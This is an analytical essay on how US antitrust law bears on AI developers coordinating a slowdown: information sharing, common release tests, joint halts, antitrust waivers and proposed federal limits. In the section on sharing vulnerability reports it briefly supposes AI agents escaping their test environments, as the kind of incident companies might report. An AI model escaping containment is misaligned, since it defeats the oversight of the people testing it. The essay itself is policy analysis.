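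The American nuclear industry shows that dozens of companies can cooperate on safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant and spreads lessons from accidents. But most of those utilities sold electricity in separate regions, so a cautious one did not lose customers to a careless one. A federal regulator could also shut a plant down. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers, and antitrust enforcers want them to compete harder. Rivalry may therefore be a bigger obstacle to a slowdown than the number of companies.

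Smaller companies may be easier to punish. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some banks had become so large that they were hard to prosecute, because a criminal charge could hurt the economy. A regulator might hesitate in the same way before stopping a company whose models run much of the country's software. But a company close to bankruptcy has little to lose from a fine.

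### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, and a company does not have to be a monopoly to break it. It covers "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade (U.S. Code, 2011). Taken literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, so the courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. In its analysis of pacing agreements, the law firm Holland & Knight describes the two ways courts decide which restraints are unreasonable.

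Some agreements are illegal *per se*, whatever their effects, such as those between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output simply to limit competition. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

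A company that commits a criminal antitrust violation can be fined $100 million or more, and its executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times their losses and collect it all from any one member of the agreement. If a joint halt cost customers $1 billion, a single laboratory could owe $3 billion.

A good motive does not excuse an agreement that illegally restricts competition under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider this argument because the Sherman Act does not let judges ask "whether competition is good or bad". The case for a pacing agreement is very similar, since it holds that competition makes AI unsafe.

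In 1984, Congress softened the antitrust rules for joint research. Under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government about a venture pay actual damages instead of triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit over it. The law firm Holland & Knight calls the protection partial. The act does not cover a promise to restrict members' other research, unless the restriction protects secrets that the venture uses or produces.

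The government can also say in advance what it will tolerate. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could properly share technical information about cyber threats, such as malware signatures, with little antitrust risk. Such statements describe how the agencies intend to use their powers. They do not bind customers who sue, although a court may find them persuasive, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq.

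### Sharing vulnerability reports

The five American frontier developers could agree to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, attempted attacks and cases in which agents escaped from tests. Of the possible agreements, this one would carry the least legal risk, because it closely resembles what the 2014 statement allows. It would help each company make a better product and leave them all free to compete. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further than the agencies by exempting the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law, initially for ten years.

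The companies would still have to be careful about what else they revealed. A useful incident report might include the fact that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. Competitors could learn from this how capable the model is and perhaps when to expect it. Mondaq's analysis advises companies to limit the exchange of commercially sensitive information. Companies could send reports to a separate body that removes such details before passing the rest on.

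### A common test before release

If the same companies created a test for dangerous abilities and agreed not to release any model that failed it, judges would probably apply the rule of reason, as they usually do to industry standards. The companies could argue that customers will trust and buy more AI if they know it has been tested. This argument is safer than the engineers' because it relies on the test improving the product, not on competition being harmful. Joint work on designing the test would probably qualify under the 1984 act. Since 2004 the act has also protected organisations that write standards, but not the companies that take part in them.

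The main danger is that large companies will use the test against small ones. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for a misuse of its boiler safety code. An executive of the leading maker of a safety device sat on the society's committee, which sent a letter suggesting that a rival's new device was unsafe. The leading maker's salesmen then showed the letter to customers. An AI test would be harder to misuse in this way if independent experts wrote it, published their criteria and let any developer take it.

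The agreement should also leave every company free to test more than the standard requires. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding on technology that cleans diesel exhaust. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had the technology to do better than European emissions rules required. Instead of competing to do so, they agreed on how large the tanks for the cleaning fluid should be and how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission accepted other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks, which did not stop anyone from making a cleaner car.

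The equivalent in AI would be an agreement between companies not to test their models for more than two weeks. A pacing agreement has the opposite aim, since its members want to be more careful than the law requires. But it has the same legal weakness as the carmakers' agreement, because it also stops companies from competing to develop better technology.

### A joint six-month halt

Suppose the companies agree not to start any training run above a certain size for six months. A plaintiff would call this a restriction on output among competitors, a kind of agreement that courts treat as illegal in itself. The companies' best hope would be to persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason because the agreement is new and unusual. Even then, they would have to show that the halt helped competition. They could cite the race models as evidence that a halt would make a catastrophe less likely, but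 a judge who followed the engineers' case would give that evidence little or no weight.

The 1984 act would not help much either, because the halt is meant to restrict research that each company does by itself. Holland & Knight suggests that companies fund safety research together but set their own timetables. That would be safer legally, but it would leave out the coordination that is needed according to the race models.

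Companies can slow down separately without breaking section 1, even if each hopes the others will follow. But they have to be careful about how they invite rivals to join. In 2006 the advertising company Valassis settled with the FTC after its chief executive told investors on a public call how it would price if a competitor ended a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, which can be unlawful even if nobody accepts. In his essays, Amodei asks governments to act, which is different. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would harm their rivals.

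The legal risk is real, because a lawsuit has already accused leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some of the coordination among companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. In a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight, he suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Because laws take time, he wrote, companies should work together on voluntary standards while legislators do their work (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

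Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call for a slowdown the same day. Mark Zuckerberg did not, and said the laboratories should police themselves and didn't need permission or a cartel to do so, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

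Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the FTC, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use the rules to keep newcomers out. Lina Khan, his Democratic predecessor, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products, and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". In his view, legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

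Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing the antitrust division when Amodei's essay came out, was more welcoming. He alluded to the 2014 statement and offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a specific concern. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, similarly thinks the companies have more room to work together than the dispute suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he says existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

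Much of this disagreement arises because people have different agreements in mind. Kanter is right about vulnerability reports and probably about a well-designed common test. His argument is weaker for a joint halt. Any company can make its own product safer, but if it slows down alone, its rivals may overtake it. Mondaq's analysis similarly says that a company may pace its own models but that a coordinated slowdown raises greater concerns.

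Others object more to the people who would be in charge than to the legal details. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure encourages a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Hanley and Rao, who called the exemption request a ruse, still want safety talks and propose a way to structure them until Washington has better leadership.

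A waiver could also outlast the emergency that justified it. In 1945 Congress suspended the main antitrust laws for insurance companies until 1948, and then let the exemption continue wherever states regulated the business. Health insurers kept it until 2021.

### What the government could do without a new law

Informal approval from officials would not protect the companies. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and argued in court that government officials had known about it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that even if officials had "winked at" the scheme or tacitly approved it, the companies had no immunity. By the same reasoning, signing the White House accord would not protect the six companies if they used their meetings to agree on a slowdown.

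The Justice Department has a more formal procedure, in which companies describe a plan and the department says whether it would sue. The process can be quick. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the antitrust agencies promised answers within seven days on joint projects to make or distribute medical supplies. But the department can change its mind, and the leadership of its antitrust division is changing. In July, Trump nominated Adam Candeub to head the division, which Woodward was overseeing at the time of the waiver dispute.

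The president may already have the power to grant something close to an antitrust waiver. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, but the attorney general must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. In 2020 the government used the act to coordinate makers and distributors of medical supplies. Using it for a joint halt in AI training would go much further than that, because the companies would be agreeing to produce less. The president would also have to support the halt, and Trump does not.

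Presidents can also use antitrust law against agreements they dislike. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, then closed it in February 2020 without bringing charges.

In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needs special protection or fits existing law. The agencies do not seem to have published new guidance on AI safety cooperation since September.

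### Limits set by law

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, takes a different route and asks Congress for a law. Amodei offers "an early outline" based on five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises them in some detail:

- Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
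- Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models, and the government can block a model that is too dangerous.
- Every frontier company admits evaluators with access like an employee's.
- Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.
- An agency sets thresholds for capability and the safeguards that each requires, and blocks models that cross a threshold without them.

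The 60-to-90-day wait started as a diplomatic proposal. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that in the first essay, Amodei suggested a speed limit on self-improving AI as part of an agreement with authoritarian governments, and compared it to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. A domestic law would be easier to get than a treaty, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

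Such a law would remove most of the need for a waiver. Section 1 applies to agreements, and a company that waits 90 days because the law requires it has not agreed to anything with its competitors. The companies could also lobby for the law together, whereas they would risk triple damages if they made a private pact with the same terms.

According to Tam in *United States*, several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, tests before release and a means of shutting down dangerous systems. However, none has become law, and Trump could veto any that Congress passes. Illinois's annual independent audits start only in 2028. Until a law passes, the companies can act separately or ask the Justice Department for approval to act together.

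When companies act separately, outsiders cannot easily check what they do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The company's 14-day wait also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities work. The post accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

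Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to the second essay within hours, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on such limits between themselves, courts would likely punish them for agreeing to restrict their products. Congress could write the same limits into law without that legal risk.

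### Whether the rules would protect the incumbents

A law can help the largest companies even if it doesn't create a cartel. Ferguson complained about regulation as well as the exemption. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology advisory council, has made the most specific version of this complaint. He says that Anthropic's lobbyists have circulated sample legislation covering models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes him as saying that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious".

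The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low for a law about the frontier. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. At half an H100's top speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, renting the chips would cost about $11 million, compared with $1.1 billion for a run of 10²⁷. Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about two-thirds of the computation that Sacks says would bring a model under the law, so its next version could easily be covered. Sacks adds that a start-up that adapts an open-weight model above the threshold would "presumably" face every obligation, which suggests the draft is unclear on this point.

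Safety is one reason to set a low threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁷ operations using only 10²⁵ in a little over four years. A law that started at 10²⁷ operations would soon miss models as capable as today's best. Congress could instead let an agency lower the threshold as algorithms improve, which would spare small companies until their models became dangerous.

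Amodei says that the regulation Anthropic has supported applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". He also opposes a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and immunity from lawsuits for companies that comply. Companies that want regulation to shield them usually ask for both, so his opposition also counts against the charge of regulatory capture. The blogger thezvi reports these positions with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But a company can support good principles in an essay while its lobbyists press for a different text, so the wording of the bill will be better evidence than Amodei's or thezvi's account of it.

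Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it, because compliance costs do not rise in proportion to a company's size. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by 15% in the week after the European Union began enforcing its data protection law in 2018. Websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

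Rules harm competition most when they let a regulator decide whether a market needs another company. From 1938 to 1978, an American airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to run major routes and approved none. Existing airlines could argue that the public did not need another competitor. Under Amodei's outline, the agency would judge whether a model is safe enough, not whether the market has enough developers. A bill that kept to this limit would be much harder for existing developers to misuse.

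The waiting period would probably not help followers as much as its critics suggest. Freedom Bunker quotes one who says that Anthropic wants rivals to wait while it catches up. Suppose Google finishes a model in January and Anthropic finishes an equally good one in April. With a 90-day wait, Google can use its model for research from April and Anthropic from July, so Google is still three months ahead. But during its 90-day wait, Google can't widen its lead by using the new model to improve the next one. A uniform wait therefore tends to keep companies in the same order while slowing the leader's gains, which helps a company in second place more than one in tenth.

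Incumbents can also gain influence through the choice of evaluators. Hot Air claims that Anthropic's founders, staff and funders are so closely tied to the AI safety movement that the outside auditors would really be Anthropic's associates. The article relies heavily on insinuations about people's private lives, but the problem is real, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and most of them know each other. Still, there has been some friction between Anthropic and evaluators. In November METR published a review of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz also says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. Evaluators paid by the government, as bank examiners in effect are, would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

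Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, worries more about the regulator, because Amodei says little about who would keep the officials honest. A president who could block any new model could also threaten a company that offended him. The investigation of the four carmakers suggests this is plausible. Courts would need to be able to review the agency's decisions quickly, and Amodei's outline does include a defined administrative process for blocking models.

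### A law that did both

Congress has combined a break-up with limits on competition before. After thousands of banks had failed, it passed the Banking Act of 1933, which made banks choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities. J.P. Morgan chose deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley in 1935. The same act banned interest on current accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap the rates on savings, because many people believed that banks competing for deposits had taken reckless risks to pay the interest. Nobody needed an antitrust waiver, since the limits came from the law. The split created new securities firms but did not increase the number of banks competing for deposits.

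Few American banks failed over the next four decades. Deposit insurance, which the act also introduced, was probably the main reason, and many economists later doubted that competition over interest had caused the earlier failures. But the two policies did not undermine each other. Congress decided which kinds of competition it wanted, and supervisors with access to the banks' books enforced the limits. A similar combination could work for AI if Congress separated the cloud companies from the laboratories and required every frontier laboratory to wait before using a new model to build the next.

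The caps on interest eventually failed because they did not cover everyone. In the 1970s, when market interest rates rose far above the caps, savers moved their money to money-market funds, which were not banks and could pay more. Congress began to phase out the caps in 1980. American limits on AI would have the same weakness if customers could switch to equally capable Chinese models.
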